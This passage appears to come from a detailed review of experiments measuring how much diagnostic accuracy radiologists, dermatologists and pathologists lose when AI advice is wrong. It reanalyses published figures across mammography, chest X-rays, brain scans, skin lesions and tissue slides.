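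The order of the sessions is another possible explanation, and it would also mean that the AI's errors caused less of the 32-point loss on missed cancers. Every reader did the unaided session first and the aided session six weeks later. If readers had become less willing to recall women by the second session, they would have missed more cancers and cleared more healthy women, which is what happened on both sets of errors. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues used the same order and found the same combination. The change in sensitivity on cancers the AI marked correctly would help separate a general reluctance to recall from the effect of a missing prompt, but the abstract does not include it.

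The eye-tracking gives some evidence that the missing prompts had an effect. On the cancers that the AI missed, readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the gaze) per second, compared with 0.47 without the AI. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes the researchers as saying that gaze changed only when the AI was wrong. If readers had merely been hurrying through the second session, their gaze would probably have changed when the AI was right too. Still, the difference is small, and the experiment included only 14 cancers that the AI missed. The readers also had little experience with AI, so their habits might change with practice.

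### Wrong AI compared with a wrong colleague

Many screening programmes have two people read each mammogram. A second reader who sees the first opinion may be misled by it, whether it comes from software or a colleague. The experiments above do not show whether software is more misleading. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*.

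Four radiologists acted as second readers of mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. They saw boxes around suspicious areas and could accept them, dismiss them or add their own. The researchers randomly varied whether the boxes came from a commercial AI or from one of five other radiologists, and whether the second readers knew the source. Nobody read the mammograms without a first opinion, so the experiment can compare the effect of wrong AI with that of a wrong colleague, but it can't measure how much accuracy radiologists lose from wrong advice compared with reading unaided.

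Final decisions were right for 80.8% of breasts when the AI read first and 85.0% when a radiologist did. Accuracy was lower with the AI first mainly because it raised more false alarms. Its specificity alone was 71.5%, compared with an average of 84.5% for the human first readers. The abstract's figure of 79.5% for the AI's specificity was calculated after the second readers had corrected some of its errors.

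When the researchers adjusted for whether the first opinion was right, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high with the AI as with a human first reader. They conclude that second readers examined the AI's opinions more critically. The AI's mistakes may also have been easier to spot. Its false alarms included 33 boxes around large calcifications, which are usually harmless, and 23 around tissue in which two experts later saw nothing abnormal. The adjustment did not account for how obvious each error was, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations. Second readers corrected 63% of the AI's false alarms about large calcifications but only 21% of those about benign masses, so how obvious the errors were probably did matter.

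The researchers chose at random whether to tell second readers that the first opinion came from the AI, which makes this comparison a cleaner test. Second readers corrected an error in 19.1% of readings when they were told, compared with 13.6% when they weren't. These percentages match 84 and 60 corrections in 440 readings each, which suggests that they are shares of all the readings that began with the AI, including those with nothing to correct. Disclosure helped, but we can't tell from these percentages what share of the AI's errors got through.

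Most of the improvement was in false alarms. Second readers caught only 20 of the 52 cancers that first readers, human or AI, had missed. They also dismissed 13 of the AI's correct marks on cancers, but none of the human first readers'. The second readers knew the mark was the AI's in only seven of the 13 cases, so distrust of AI cannot fully explain the dismissals. Sossavi and colleagues suggest that the lesions may have been subtle, the boxes badly placed, or the readers overloaded by the AI's false alarms.

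## Chest and bone X-rays and brain scans

Physicians reading chest X-rays followed wrong advice about as often when they thought it came from AI as when they thought it came from an experienced radiologist. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) showed eight cases to 138 radiologists and to 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each case had a short history, a list of findings and a proposed diagnosis. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some participants it came from an AI called CHEST-AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

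Each participant received wrong advice on two of the eight cases, chosen at random. Radiologists were about 40 percentage points more accurate when the advice was right than when it was wrong, and the other physicians about 38 points. Every X-ray came with right advice for some participants and wrong advice for others, so differences in difficulty between X-rays cannot explain these gaps. But nobody read the X-rays without advice, so the loss from wrong advice is unknown, and it is probably smaller than these gaps.

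The two groups differed more than their accuracy gaps suggest. Among the radiologists, 28% rejected both wrong diagnoses and 28% rejected neither, compared with 17% and 42% of the other physicians. These shares give a rough estimate of each group's accuracy with wrong advice, and adding the gap gives its accuracy with right advice.

| Group | Correct when the advice was right | Correct when the advice was wrong | Right-wrong gap (points) |
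|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Radiologists | about 90% | about 50% | 40 |
| Internal and emergency medicine | about 75% | about 38% | 38 |

The less specialised physicians did worse with both kinds of advice, which subtracting one accuracy score from the other doesn't show. They accepted about 75% of the right diagnoses and 62% of the wrong ones, so they could barely tell the two apart. Radiologists accepted about 90% of the right diagnoses and 50% of the wrong ones. These figures may overstate how well both groups did, because the researchers scored any rejection of a wrong diagnosis as correct, even when the physician replaced it with another wrong one.

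In the study by Gaube and colleagues, radiologists rated the advice as poorer when they thought an AI had produced it, but this did not significantly affect their accuracy. In the double-reading experiment by Sossavi and colleagues, second readers corrected more errors when they knew that the first opinion came from an AI. One possible reason is that some of the AI's errors in that experiment were easy to spot, so readers who were suspicious could find them. Gaube and colleagues had six radiologists check that the wrong advice was plausible, which may have made suspicion less useful.

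Experience didn't clearly protect clinicians from wrong advice either. In the Cologne mammography experiment, the gap in accuracy between cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong narrowed with experience. But none of the personal characteristics that Gaube and colleagues measured, including years of practice, significantly predicted who would follow wrong advice. Each physician in that study saw only two cases with wrong advice, so it is hard to tell whether those who followed it were prone to do so or did so by chance.

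### Lung cancers that the AI called normal

Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, did include an unaided reading, which came first. Radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, at least a month apart, and decided each time whether the patient needed a follow-up CT scan. Half of the patients had lung cancer. In the last three readings, the radiologists saw a result of "normal" or "abnormal" that supposedly came from an AI program but had been chosen by one of the researchers. These results were wrong for 12 patients: four with cancer were labelled "normal", and eight without cancer were labelled "abnormal".

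The researchers also varied how they presented the results. They told the radiologists either that the AI result would stay in the patient's file or that it would be deleted. In the last session, they drew a box around the suspicious area whenever the result was "abnormal".

| AI result | Cancers missed when the AI said "normal" | Unneeded CT scans when the AI said "abnormal" |
|---|---:|---:|
| None (same patients) | 2.7% | 51.4% |
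| Kept on file, no box | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| Deleted, no box | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| Kept on file, with box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

Wrong AI advice therefore lowered the radiologists' accuracy by 18 to 30 percentage points on the cancers and 29 to 35 points on the healthy patients. Working alone, they had judged nearly all of these cancers correctly but only about half of the healthy patients, so they lost 18 to 31% of their correct answers on the cancers and 60 to 71% on the healthy patients.

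Every radiologist did the unaided reading first, as in some of the mammography experiments, but this weakness matters less here. If the radiologists had become more reluctant to order CT scans over time, they would have missed more cancers but ordered fewer unneeded scans. Instead, both errors increased. General carelessness wouldn't explain this result either, because the radiologists did better with the AI than without it when its result was right.

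The size of the loss is much less certain than its direction. Bernstein and colleagues excluded one of the six radiologists, who had guessed that the experiment was about their own behaviour. The remaining five each read four missed cancers, which gave 20 readings per session. The percentages are estimates from a statistical model, with a 95% confidence interval of 21.5% to 46.9% for the 33.0% figure and 19% to 82% for unneeded scans without AI. An experimenter also read each AI result aloud over a video call, which may have made it harder to ignore than a label on a screen.

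The boxes probably helped less than the table suggests. The session with boxes always came last, when the radiologists had already seen every X-ray three times. The four missed cancers never had a box, because the AI had called them normal. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that boxes on other X-rays saved effort, which left the radiologists more attention for those without one. Practice could also explain the improvement.

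The comparison between keeping and deleting the AI result is better evidence, because the researchers varied the order of those two sessions. Unneeded scans were significantly more common when the radiologists thought the result would stay on file. The difference was only 5.5 points, but it might be larger in practice, where radiologists, unlike those in the experiment, could be sued for ignoring the AI.

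### False marks on brain scans

A cerebral aneurysm is a bulge in an artery of the brain, which can burst and cause a severe bleed. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine radiologists in Munich on 20 MR angiograms, which are magnetic resonance images of blood vessels. Ten of the scans had at least one false mark from a commercial AI product, and the other ten had only correct ones. The false marks were real errors by the product, but the researchers selected scans that contained them. Each radiologist read half of the scans with AI and half without, then swapped at least four weeks later, so practice could not favour either condition much.

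The radiologists rated each artery from 1 (aneurysm certainly absent) to 4 (certainly present). With three radiologists per group and ten false marks, each group gave 30 ratings with the AI and 30 without it.

| Group | Rated 1 without AI | Rated 1 with the false mark | Follow-up recommended without AI | Follow-up recommended with the false mark |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Inexperienced | 19 of 30 (63.3%) | 7 of 30 (23.3%) | 10 | 22 |
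| Moderately experienced | 18 of 30 (60.0%) | 14 of 30 (46.7%) | 11 | 12 |
| Very experienced | 19 of 30 (63.3%) | 19 of 30 (63.3%) | 11 | 9 |

The inexperienced readers' fall of 40 points is not a loss of accuracy in the ordinary sense. A rating of 2 means that an aneurysm is likely absent, and it also counted as correct, so a reader who moved from 1 to 2 only became less certain.

Specificity is a better measure of the accuracy loss. Every scan without an aneurysm had a false AI mark, and the other ten scans had true ones. Specificity fell from 81% to 66% among inexperienced readers, but rose by 9 percentage points among moderately experienced readers and 6 among very experienced ones. With so few readings, none of these changes was statistically significant.

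A false mark's effect on follow-up may matter more for patients than its effect on the rating. Inexperienced readers recommended follow-up for 22 of the 30 false marks, compared with 10 without AI, and the whole increase was in MRI scans. Some readers apparently thought an aneurysm was unlikely but still wanted another scan. Two radiologists said they would feel obliged to follow up an AI finding for legal reasons even if they doubted it. This fits the small effect of keeping results on file in the chest X-ray experiment.

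False marks would be common in practice. The Munich researchers assume that 2% of patients have an aneurysm and that the AI has a sensitivity of 91.2% and a specificity of 83.5%. On those assumptions, the AI would wrongly flag about 16% of all patients, and only about one flagged patient in ten would have an aneurysm. (The paper gives one in nine, apparently because it divides the true positives by the false positives alone.)

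With AI, the inexperienced readers also found all the aneurysms, compared with 69% without it. The scans were chosen because the AI had marked them, correctly or incorrectly, and the researchers did not test what happens when the AI misses an aneurysm. Several readers said they trusted the product to be highly sensitive, so a missing mark might well mislead them.

The reference standard is weaker than a biopsy. Two senior neuroradiologists agreed on all 20 scans, but only one patient had undergone catheter angiography, the definitive test. Even the very experienced readers wanted follow-up in 11 of their 30 readings without AI, so some of the false marks may have been on arteries that would look suspicious to any reader.

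### Small losses on bone X-rays

*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) found a much smaller loss among radiographers, who take X-rays and in Britain sometimes also interpret them. Forty qualified radiographers and 54 students each judged three examinations of the arm or hand from a set of 21. They answered first without help, then after seeing a heatmap of the areas that had influenced the AI, and finally after seeing its diagnosis and percentage confidence. The AI had performed well in the laboratory but was right on only 12 of these 21 examinations.

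| Participants and AI output | Correct before AI | Correct after all AI output | Change (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All, AI right | 49.2% | 62.6% | +13.4 |
| All, AI wrong | 62.3% | 57.5% | −4.8 |
| Students, AI wrong | 59.0% | 49.4% | −9.6 |
| Qualified radiographers, AI wrong | 68.6% | 64.3% | −4.3 |

The participants chose between two answers, so chance was 50%. The students had little skill to lose on the examinations that the AI got wrong. They began 9 points above chance and fell to chance when they saw the wrong output. Nearly half of the participants used a mobile phone, which probably lowered their accuracy from the start.

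The AI made its mistakes on the easier examinations, judging by the answers given without AI help. In *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024), by contrast, physicians did much worse on the chest X-rays that the AI got wrong, but they did about as badly on those X-rays without AI output. The paper attributes the drop partly to excessive trust in AI, but most of it seems to be due to the difficulty of the images.

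The radiographers' accuracy was 62.6% when the AI was right and 57.5% when it was wrong, a gap of only 5.1 points. The gap was small because the cases the AI got wrong were easier, with unaided accuracy 13.1 points higher than on the cases it got right. This difference nearly cancelled the 13.4-point gain from right output, so it is a coincidence that the gap is close to the 4.8-point loss from wrong output.

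There are two reasons to treat the 4.8 points with caution. Rainey and colleagues report no significant change when the AI was wrong. They also scored the initial answers for each image but the final answers for the whole examination, after participants had seen every view. Seeing more views should help with or without AI, so the comparison may understate the harm from wrong output and overstate the benefit of correct output. Participants also gave an answer after reviewing all the images and before seeing the AI's diagnosis, but the researchers left it out of their analysis.

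The averages also give each examination equal weight, however many people judged it. If every answer counts equally instead, the students' loss falls from 9.6 points to about 6, and the qualified radiographers' loss stays at about 4. Both groups may have lost less accuracy because they committed to an answer before seeing the AI's, whereas the Munich radiologists were told to look at the AI marks before the scan itself.

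### When radiologists disagree with the AI

*External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* (Pauling, Laidlow-Singh and colleagues, 2025) tested a commercial AI on children with osteogenesis imperfecta, or brittle bone disease. These children's bones look unusual after repeated fractures, and the AI had no specific training on such patients. Seven radiologists read 336 images from 48 children, first alone and then, at least eight weeks later, with the AI. In 86 instances, at least five of the seven disagreed with the AI, and they were right in 76. In those 76, the AI had missed a fracture 52 times and raised a false alarm 24 times.

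The count compares the AI's output with what the radiologists marked in the first round, before they had seen that output. It shows that most of them could recognise these errors independently. It doesn't show whether they resisted the wrong advice and kept their correct answers, which are the only answers where a loss can occur.

Pauling and colleagues also counted how often each radiologist changed an answer between the rounds, and the loss in accuracy can be estimated from these counts. The AI was wrong on 60 images.

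| AI error | Images | Changed from right to wrong, per reader | Changed from wrong to right, per reader | Wrong-advice loss (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Missed fracture | 29 | 4.9 | 2.1 | 9 |
| False alarm | 31 | 1.6 | 3.9 | −7 |
| All | 60 | 6.4 | 6.0 | 1 |

The loss averaged about one point, but it was 9 points for fractures the AI missed. Even 9 points may be too low, because radiologists were counted as correct if they marked a fracture anywhere on an image that had one. When each fracture was scored separately, the loss was about 12 points on the 80 fractures the AI missed.

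The aided reading always came second, as in two of the mammography experiments, so a growing reluctance to mark anything could explain this pattern. But with the AI, the radiologists recognised fractures in about 7 percentage points more of the images where it had correctly flagged one. Reluctance alone would have lowered that figure, so the AI's missing marks probably did mislead them.

Overall, the radiologists' accuracy per image rose from 84.6% to 91.6% with AI help, although the AI alone scored 82.1%. The gain came mainly from radiologists withdrawing false alarms. All seven had a special interest in children's radiology, and general radiologists might change more correct answers to wrong ones when the AI misses a fracture.

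*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) used hospital records to study more than 100,000 scans read by nearly 400 radiologists after a hospital system introduced an AI for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive findings at first and 12% by the second year. They may have learned when the AI was reliable, or they may have stopped checking it as carefully. Agreement rates can't show which happened without an independent reference standard for whether each patient had a clot.

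Follow-up scans only partly fill that gap. When radiologists had diagnosed a clot despite a negative AI result, both the radiologists and the AI found no clot in 54% of follow-up scans done within 30 days. Some of the original diagnoses may have been wrong, but in other patients the clot may have dissolved with treatment.

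## Skin lesions

Dreiseitl and Binder found in *Do physicians value decision support?* (2005) that dermatologists changed their diagnosis of a skin lesion in 24% of cases where a computer system's diagnosis differed from theirs. For each of 25 images, the 52 volunteers rated how malignant the lesion looked and said whether they would cut it out. They then saw the system's answers and could revise their own.

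Dreiseitl and Binder's 24% is the share of disagreements with the system in which dermatologists switched their answer. It includes cases where the system was right, so accuracy could have risen or fallen. If the system was right in two-thirds of the disagreements, and dermatologists switched equally often whether it was right or wrong, they would correct 16 mistakes and change 8 right answers to wrong ones in every 100 disagreements. If the system was right in only a third, they would correct 8 mistakes and change 16 right answers to wrong ones, with the same switching rate.

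### Planted errors with seven possible diagnoses

Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020) ran the experiments in *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* on DermaChallenge, a Medical University of Vienna website that people could use on a phone. The main experiment had 302 raters from 41 countries. More than half were board-certified dermatologists, and another quarter were dermatology residents. The researchers scored the raters' answers against a reference standard.

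The raters looked at dermoscopic images, which show the skin under magnification, and chose one of seven diagnoses. Three were cancers or their precursors, including melanoma, and four were benign, including ordinary moles. Each batch had 28 images, four of each kind, so random guessing would be right about 14% of the time. The correct diagnosis came from pathology reports for about half of the image collection, and from follow-up or expert consensus for most of the rest. The researchers left out lesions with ambiguous pathology reports, which probably removed many that pathologists disagree about.

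Raters answered alone, then saw one of four aids and could change their answer:

- a neural network's probability for each of the seven diagnoses
- the network's probability that the lesion was malignant
- similar images with known diagnoses, which the network had retrieved
- the share of earlier human raters who had chosen each diagnosis

Showing raters the network's seven probabilities raised their accuracy from 63.6% to 77.0%. Showing them only the probability of malignancy didn't improve accuracy, perhaps because it doesn't help a rater tell one cancer from another. The similar images didn't improve it either.

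In a separate experiment with 155 raters, Tschandl and colleagues altered some of the network's outputs so that the highest of the seven probabilities went to a random wrong diagnosis. Each test included seven images with the real output and two with altered output. With the real output, raters' accuracy rose by a median of 9.5 percentage points. With the altered output, it fell a median of 6.3 percentage points below their unaided accuracy.

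Wrong advice therefore lowered a typical rater's accuracy by about 6 points. If raters working alone were right on 63.6% of the altered images, as in the main experiment, they lost about a tenth of their correct answers and ended at roughly 57%. The gap in accuracy between right and wrong advice was about 16 points, since the planted errors had little to do with how hard an image was. The 9.5-point gain understates the benefit of right advice, because the network's real output was wrong on about a fifth of such images.

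It is unclear how much the raters' experience protected them. Tschandl and colleagues report that faulty output could mislead raters at every level of experience, but they show each group's loss only in a chart, and only 14 raters had more than ten years of experience. In the main experiment, the least experienced raters changed 26.0% of their answers and the experts 14.7%. These figures include changes for the better. Experts who disagreed with the network's first choice switched 29.8% of the time when they were confident and 53.9% when they were not. The researchers counted an answer as confident if it was faster than the rater's own average.

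The method of planting errors could have made the measured loss too small or too large. A random wrong diagnosis may be absurd, such as a cluster of blood vessels for an obvious mole, and raters can easily reject it, which would make the loss too small. But the altered output gave the wrong diagnosis the high probability that the network had given the right one, whereas a working system usually gives a lower probability to its first choice when it is wrong. This could have made the loss too large, because raters in the main experiment were more likely to switch when the network gave its first choice a much higher probability than theirs.

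### Natural errors on melanomas and moles

Maron, Utikal and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effect on Dermatologists’ Accuracy*, tested a network whose errors were not planted by the researchers. Twelve German dermatologists each classified a different set of 100 dermoscopic images, half melanomas and half moles, all confirmed by biopsy. They classified the images first unaided, then with the network's answer, its confidence and their own earlier answer on screen.

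The dermatologists' accuracy rose from 65.0% to 73.6%, and all 12 improved. Maron and colleagues also report how often the dermatologists and the network were right or wrong together, and how often the dermatologists then changed their answers. We can use those figures to estimate the dermatologists' accuracy when the network was right and when it was wrong.

| Dermatologists' accuracy | Network right (82% of images) | Network wrong (18% of images) | All images |
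|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Without AI | 67% | 56% | 65% |
| With AI | 82% | 34% | 74% |
| Change (points) | +15 | −22 | +9 |

When the AI was wrong, the dermatologists' accuracy fell by about 22 percentage points, from slightly above half to well below half. They lost 39% of their correct answers. This estimate comes from roughly 200 readings, and the confidence interval for the switching rate alone allows a loss of 13 to 31 points.

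The right-wrong gap was 48 points, more than twice the loss. Of the difference between the gap and the loss, 15 points came from the help that right output gave and 11 from the images themselves, which were harder for the dermatologists even without AI. *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* (2026) also found that images that were hard for AI were hard for physicians. Physicians' accuracy fell sharply on dermoscopic images that several networks had misclassified, and they agreed with each other less. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, was 0.456 on the control images and 0.275 on the misclassified ones.

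The dermatologists in Maron's experiment switched to the network's answer in 43% of their disagreements with it, far more often than Dreiseitl and Binder's volunteers did. They still gained accuracy overall because the network was right in nearly three-quarters of those disagreements. They were not very good at choosing when to switch, and did so almost as often when the network was wrong (39%) as when it was right (46%).

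The network's confidence score could have helped the dermatologists choose. When they disagreed with the network, its score averaged 65% if it was right and 33% if it was wrong. The dermatologists switched more often when the score was high, but this tendency was too weak to prevent most of the harmful switches. The gap in scores suggests that the planted errors in the Vienna experiment were harder to spot than real ones, because they came with the confidence of a right answer.

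All 12 dermatologists were co-authors of the paper. They knew beforehand that half of the lesions were melanomas and that the network was right about 80% of the time. That knowledge gave them good reason to defer to the network, since they were right on only 65% of the images without its help.

### Rashes with free-text answers

In *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024) found that physicians lost almost no accuracy when the AI was wrong. They showed physicians photographs of inflammatory-looking skin diseases online. Their main analysis covers 296 dermatologists and 350 primary-care physicians. Participants typed up to three diagnoses, then saw the AI's suggestion if they had not already listed it. They could put the suggestion first, add it to their list or ignore it.

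The task was very hard. Without AI, the leading diagnosis was right in 27% of dermatologists' answers on the eight main diseases and 13% of primary-care physicians'. With an AI that was right 47% of the time, those figures rose to 36% and 22%. Other participants saw a version that was right 84% of the time because the researchers had replaced some of its wrong suggestions.

When the AI's suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell by 1.2 percentage points in both groups. Neither fall was statistically significant, but judging from the p-values, losses of up to about 5 points for the dermatologists and 3.5 for the primary-care physicians would also fit the data.

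The loss was small partly because these physicians made few correct diagnoses without the AI. If they were as accurate on the images with wrong suggestions as on the main diseases overall, a 1.2-point loss is about 4% of the dermatologists' correct answers and 9% of the primary-care physicians'. When all three of their own diagnoses were wrong, the dermatologists put the AI's wrong suggestion first in 10% of cases and the primary-care physicians in 14%. This did not lower their accuracy because they were already wrong.

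Participants also had good reason to be wary, because they learned the right answer after every image and could see how often the AI was wrong. The option of adding a suggestion lower down the list may have helped too, since they could include the AI's diagnosis without giving up their first choice. When the button for replacing the leading diagnosis came last instead of first, AI-assisted accuracy was 12 points lower for dermatologists and 7 points lower for primary-care physicians. They were less inclined to put the AI's suggestion first, so they missed some of the benefit when it was right.

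In all of these experiments, physicians answered before they saw the AI's output. A later experiment with 623 lay people and 153 primary-care physicians, published in Nature Medicine in August 2026, also varied whether participants saw the output before or after answering. Both groups did worse with wrong output when they saw it first. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that the lay people tended to trust wrong advice, while the clinicians were more likely to recognise it. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* says the findings suggest that making users commit to a first hypothesis may reduce overreliance. If so, physicians would probably lose more accuracy in a clinic where the AI's answer is on screen from the start than they did in the earlier skin experiments.

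### A loss inside an average gain

*Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis* (Krakowski, Kim and colleagues, 2024) reports that most studies of AI and skin cancer have compared clinicians with AI, without considering how clinicians use it. Its meta-analysis combined ten studies that measured clinicians' accuracy with and without AI. With AI, pooled sensitivity rose from 74.8% to 81.1% and pooled specificity from 81.5% to 86.1%. Non-dermatologists improved most.

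As with the early mammography software, these averages can hide a loss of accuracy on the cases the AI gets wrong. Suppose the AI recognises 850 of 1,000 skin cancers and calls the other 150 benign.

| Cancers that clinicians recognise | AI right (850) | AI wrong (150) | All 1,000 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Without AI | 658 (77.4%) | 90 (60.0%) | 748 (74.8%) |
| With AI | 751 (88.4%) | 60 (40.0%) | 811 (81.1%) |
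| Change | +93 | −30 | +63 |

The totals match the pooled sensitivities exactly, yet clinicians lose a third of their correct answers on the cancers that the AI misses. The totals would be the same if clinicians ignored every wrong AI answer and correctly identified 63 more cancers where the AI was right. The pooled figures don't show which case is closer to the truth.

Krakowski and colleagues note that two of the studies they reviewed found that clinicians performed worse when the AI was wrong. One was by Tschandl and colleagues, but the meta-analysis used data from that study's main experiment, not the one with planted errors. Including planted errors in an average would make little sense, because the experimenters decide how many there are.

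In the hypothetical example, the average gain would disappear if the AI missed about 35% of the cancers and clinicians reacted to it in the same way. For Maron's dermatologists, it would disappear if the AI was wrong on about 40% of all images. Clinicians who noticed that many errors would probably trust the AI less, so the gain may persist at higher error rates.

Error rates that high do occur outside the collections on which developers test their systems. Tschandl and colleagues also tried their network on photographs taken by patients. It gave the right specific diagnosis for only 53.9% of images of kinds missing from its training, such as poor-quality photographs and lesions without pigment, compared with 76.2% of the rest. The ASCO Post's *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis* describes a diagnostic study of 652 physicians and 1,117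 standardized cases. According to McNulty (2026), in *Experienced dermatologists outperform AI in real-world skin cancer diagnosis*, the best AI's accuracy was 72.2%, compared with 56.7% for an older network and 74.2% for dermatologists with more than ten years of experience.

A wrong diagnosis is not always dangerous, though. *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* covers the first 1,230 lesions that specialist clinics saw after an AI assessment. The AI's diagnosis matched the final pathology report in only 28.6% of cases, but the AI was highly sensitive to cancer. Its makers designed it to be cautious, so it may label a lesion a melanoma even when it assigns a much higher probability to a harmless mole. A dermatologist who follows that kind of error may remove a harmless mole but won't miss a cancer because of it.

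There is little evidence on how dermatologists use such output when they see patients in person. *Prospective Evidence on Artificial Intelligence−Assisted Melanoma Diagnostics* reviews 11 studies, only one of which reported dermatologists' accuracy with AI assistance.

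## Tissue slides and disputed correct answers

Many of the skin experiments scored dermatologists against the reports of pathologists, who diagnose disease from thin slices of stained tissue. Pathologists make mistakes too, and some now use AI. In one experiment, wrong AI output cut their odds of a correct diagnosis to about a quarter. In another, about 7% of assessments changed from right to wrong, and in a large trial accuracy fell in only 0.6% of readings. These figures look so different mainly because the researchers calculated them differently.

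### Two types of liver cancer

In *Impact of a deep learning assistant on the histopathologic classification*, Kiani, Uyumazturk and colleagues (2020) asked 11 pathologists at Stanford to distinguish hepatocellular carcinoma from cholangiocarcinoma, the two most common cancers that start in the liver. A liver transplant is an accepted treatment for hepatocellular carcinoma but is often unsuitable for cholangiocarcinoma.

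Each pathologist read the same 80 slides in two sessions, at least two weeks apart. They used the AI for half of the slides in the first session and for the other half in the second. Pathologists chose one or more patches of tumour to upload, and the AI examined only those patches, not the whole slide. It returned a probability for each cancer and a heatmap.

When the AI was right, the odds of a correct diagnosis were 4.3 times as high with it as without it. When it was wrong, they were 0.25 times as high (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.51). This ratio compares odds, so it doesn't mean the pathologists kept only a quarter of their correct answers. Kiani and colleagues do not report unaided accuracy on the slides the AI got wrong, and a later review, *Artificial Intelligence in Hepatocellular Carcinoma*, also gives only the odds ratio. Kiani and colleagues' totals imply that pathologists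 with the AI were right in about 57% of the readings where it was wrong, or odds of 1.3 to 1. Dividing by 0.25 gives estimated unaided odds of about 5.2 to 1, or 84% accuracy.

| Pathologists' accuracy | AI right (84% of readings) | AI wrong (16% of readings) | All readings |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Without AI | about 91% | about 84% | 89.8% |
| With AI | about 98% | about 57% | 91.4% |
| Change (points) | +7 | −27 | +1.6 |

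The wrong-advice loss was therefore about 27 percentage points, or a third of the correct answers. The confidence interval for the odds ratio corresponds to a loss of roughly 15 to 34 points. The true loss may be towards the lower end of that range, because the odds ratio comes from a model that adjusts for differences between slides and between pathologists. Such models usually give more extreme ratios than the raw counts do.

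An unaided accuracy of 84% suggests that many of the slides the AI got wrong were not especially hard for people. One possible reason, according to Kiani and colleagues, is that pathologists may have chosen patches carelessly when the diagnosis seemed obvious, which would have given the AI less useful information.

The researchers also suggest that pathologists relied more on the AI for difficult slides. When the AI was wrong, pathologists' accuracy was 31% on grade 3 tumours, whose cells look least like normal tissue, compared with 65% on grades 1 and 2. But they did worse on grade 3 tumours even without AI (76% against 92%), and probably worse still on the ones the AI got wrong. The 31% also comes from only about 35 readings, so it is weak evidence that difficulty increased the accuracy lost when the AI was wrong.

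Overall, the AI did not significantly improve the pathologists' accuracy. It did significantly improve accuracy among the nine who remained after the researchers left out two who fitted none of their experience groups. Those two had the highest unaided accuracy of any group, and their accuracy fell from 96.9% to 93.1% with the AI. That is a drop of six correct diagnoses out of 160, which could be due to chance.

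### Rates that count every reading

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology professionals to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. Laboratories need this estimate before some genetic tests because a sample with too few tumour cells can give a false negative. The participants first worked alone, then repeated the task two weeks later with predictions from a working AI. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the reference standard, since direct DNA sequencing requires at least that share of tumour cells.

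In 67 of the 560 assisted assessments, participants crossed the 25% line to agree with the AI. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these and made a new one in 38. Rosbach and colleagues divide 38 by 560 to get an automation bias rate of about 7% and compare it with rates of 6% to 11% in other medical specialties.

The 560 assessments include all those where the AI was right and so could not have misled anyone. Goddard's rate for British general practitioners had the same weakness. The result also depends heavily on how many images the AI put on the wrong side of 25%, which the article on tumour cells doesn't report.

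| Images the AI got wrong | Assessments with wrong advice | Share that changed from right to wrong |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 of 20 | 56 | 68% |
| 5 of 20 | 140 | 27% |
| 10 of 20 | 280 | 14% |

There must have been at least two such images, because 28 people could make at most 28 harmful changes on a single image. The AI made substantial errors in identifying cells on about half of the images, but many of those errors may not have moved its estimate across the cutoff.

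Even with the right denominator, this count would not measure the accuracy lost to wrong advice. Some participants may have changed from wrong to right despite wrong advice, and those changes should be subtracted. Other participants' estimates might have crossed the 25% cutoff on a second attempt without any AI, especially if the true percentage was close to it.

The estimates themselves are more informative than the 25% rule. The AI reduced the average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points, and from 15.3 to 12.2 when participants had only ten seconds per image. In the 234 assessments where the AI's prediction was further from the truth than the participant's first estimate, participants still gave the prediction about half as much weight as their own estimate. There were 19 harmful changes with the countdown and 19 without it, but the resulting estimates were further from the truth with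 the countdown (27.8 points against 19.4).

The lung trial reports enough detail to calculate a loss. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), eight pathologists read 658 cases with and without AI, four weeks apart and in random order. Accuracy rose from 83.2% to 91.7% with the AI. In 32 of the 5,264 pairs of readings (0.6%), a pathologist was right without the AI and wrong with it. In 12 of those 32 (0.2% of all pairs), the pathologist had adopted a wrong answer from the AI.

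These rates are low mostly because the AI was right 97.7% of the time. It was wrong on only 15 cases, so the eight pathologists made 120 readings of those cases. Counts elsewhere in the paper show how they did.

| Task | Cases the AI got wrong | Readings | Correct without AI | Correct with AI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Did the tumour start in the lung or spread there? | 3 | 24 | 16 | 13 |
| Benign or malignant, during surgery | 2 | 16 | 3 | 4 |
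| Which of two types of lung cancer | 3 | 24 | 6 | 2 |
| Where a spreading tumour began | 7 | 56 | 9 | 7 |
| All | 15 | 120 | 34 (28.3%) | 26 (21.7%) |

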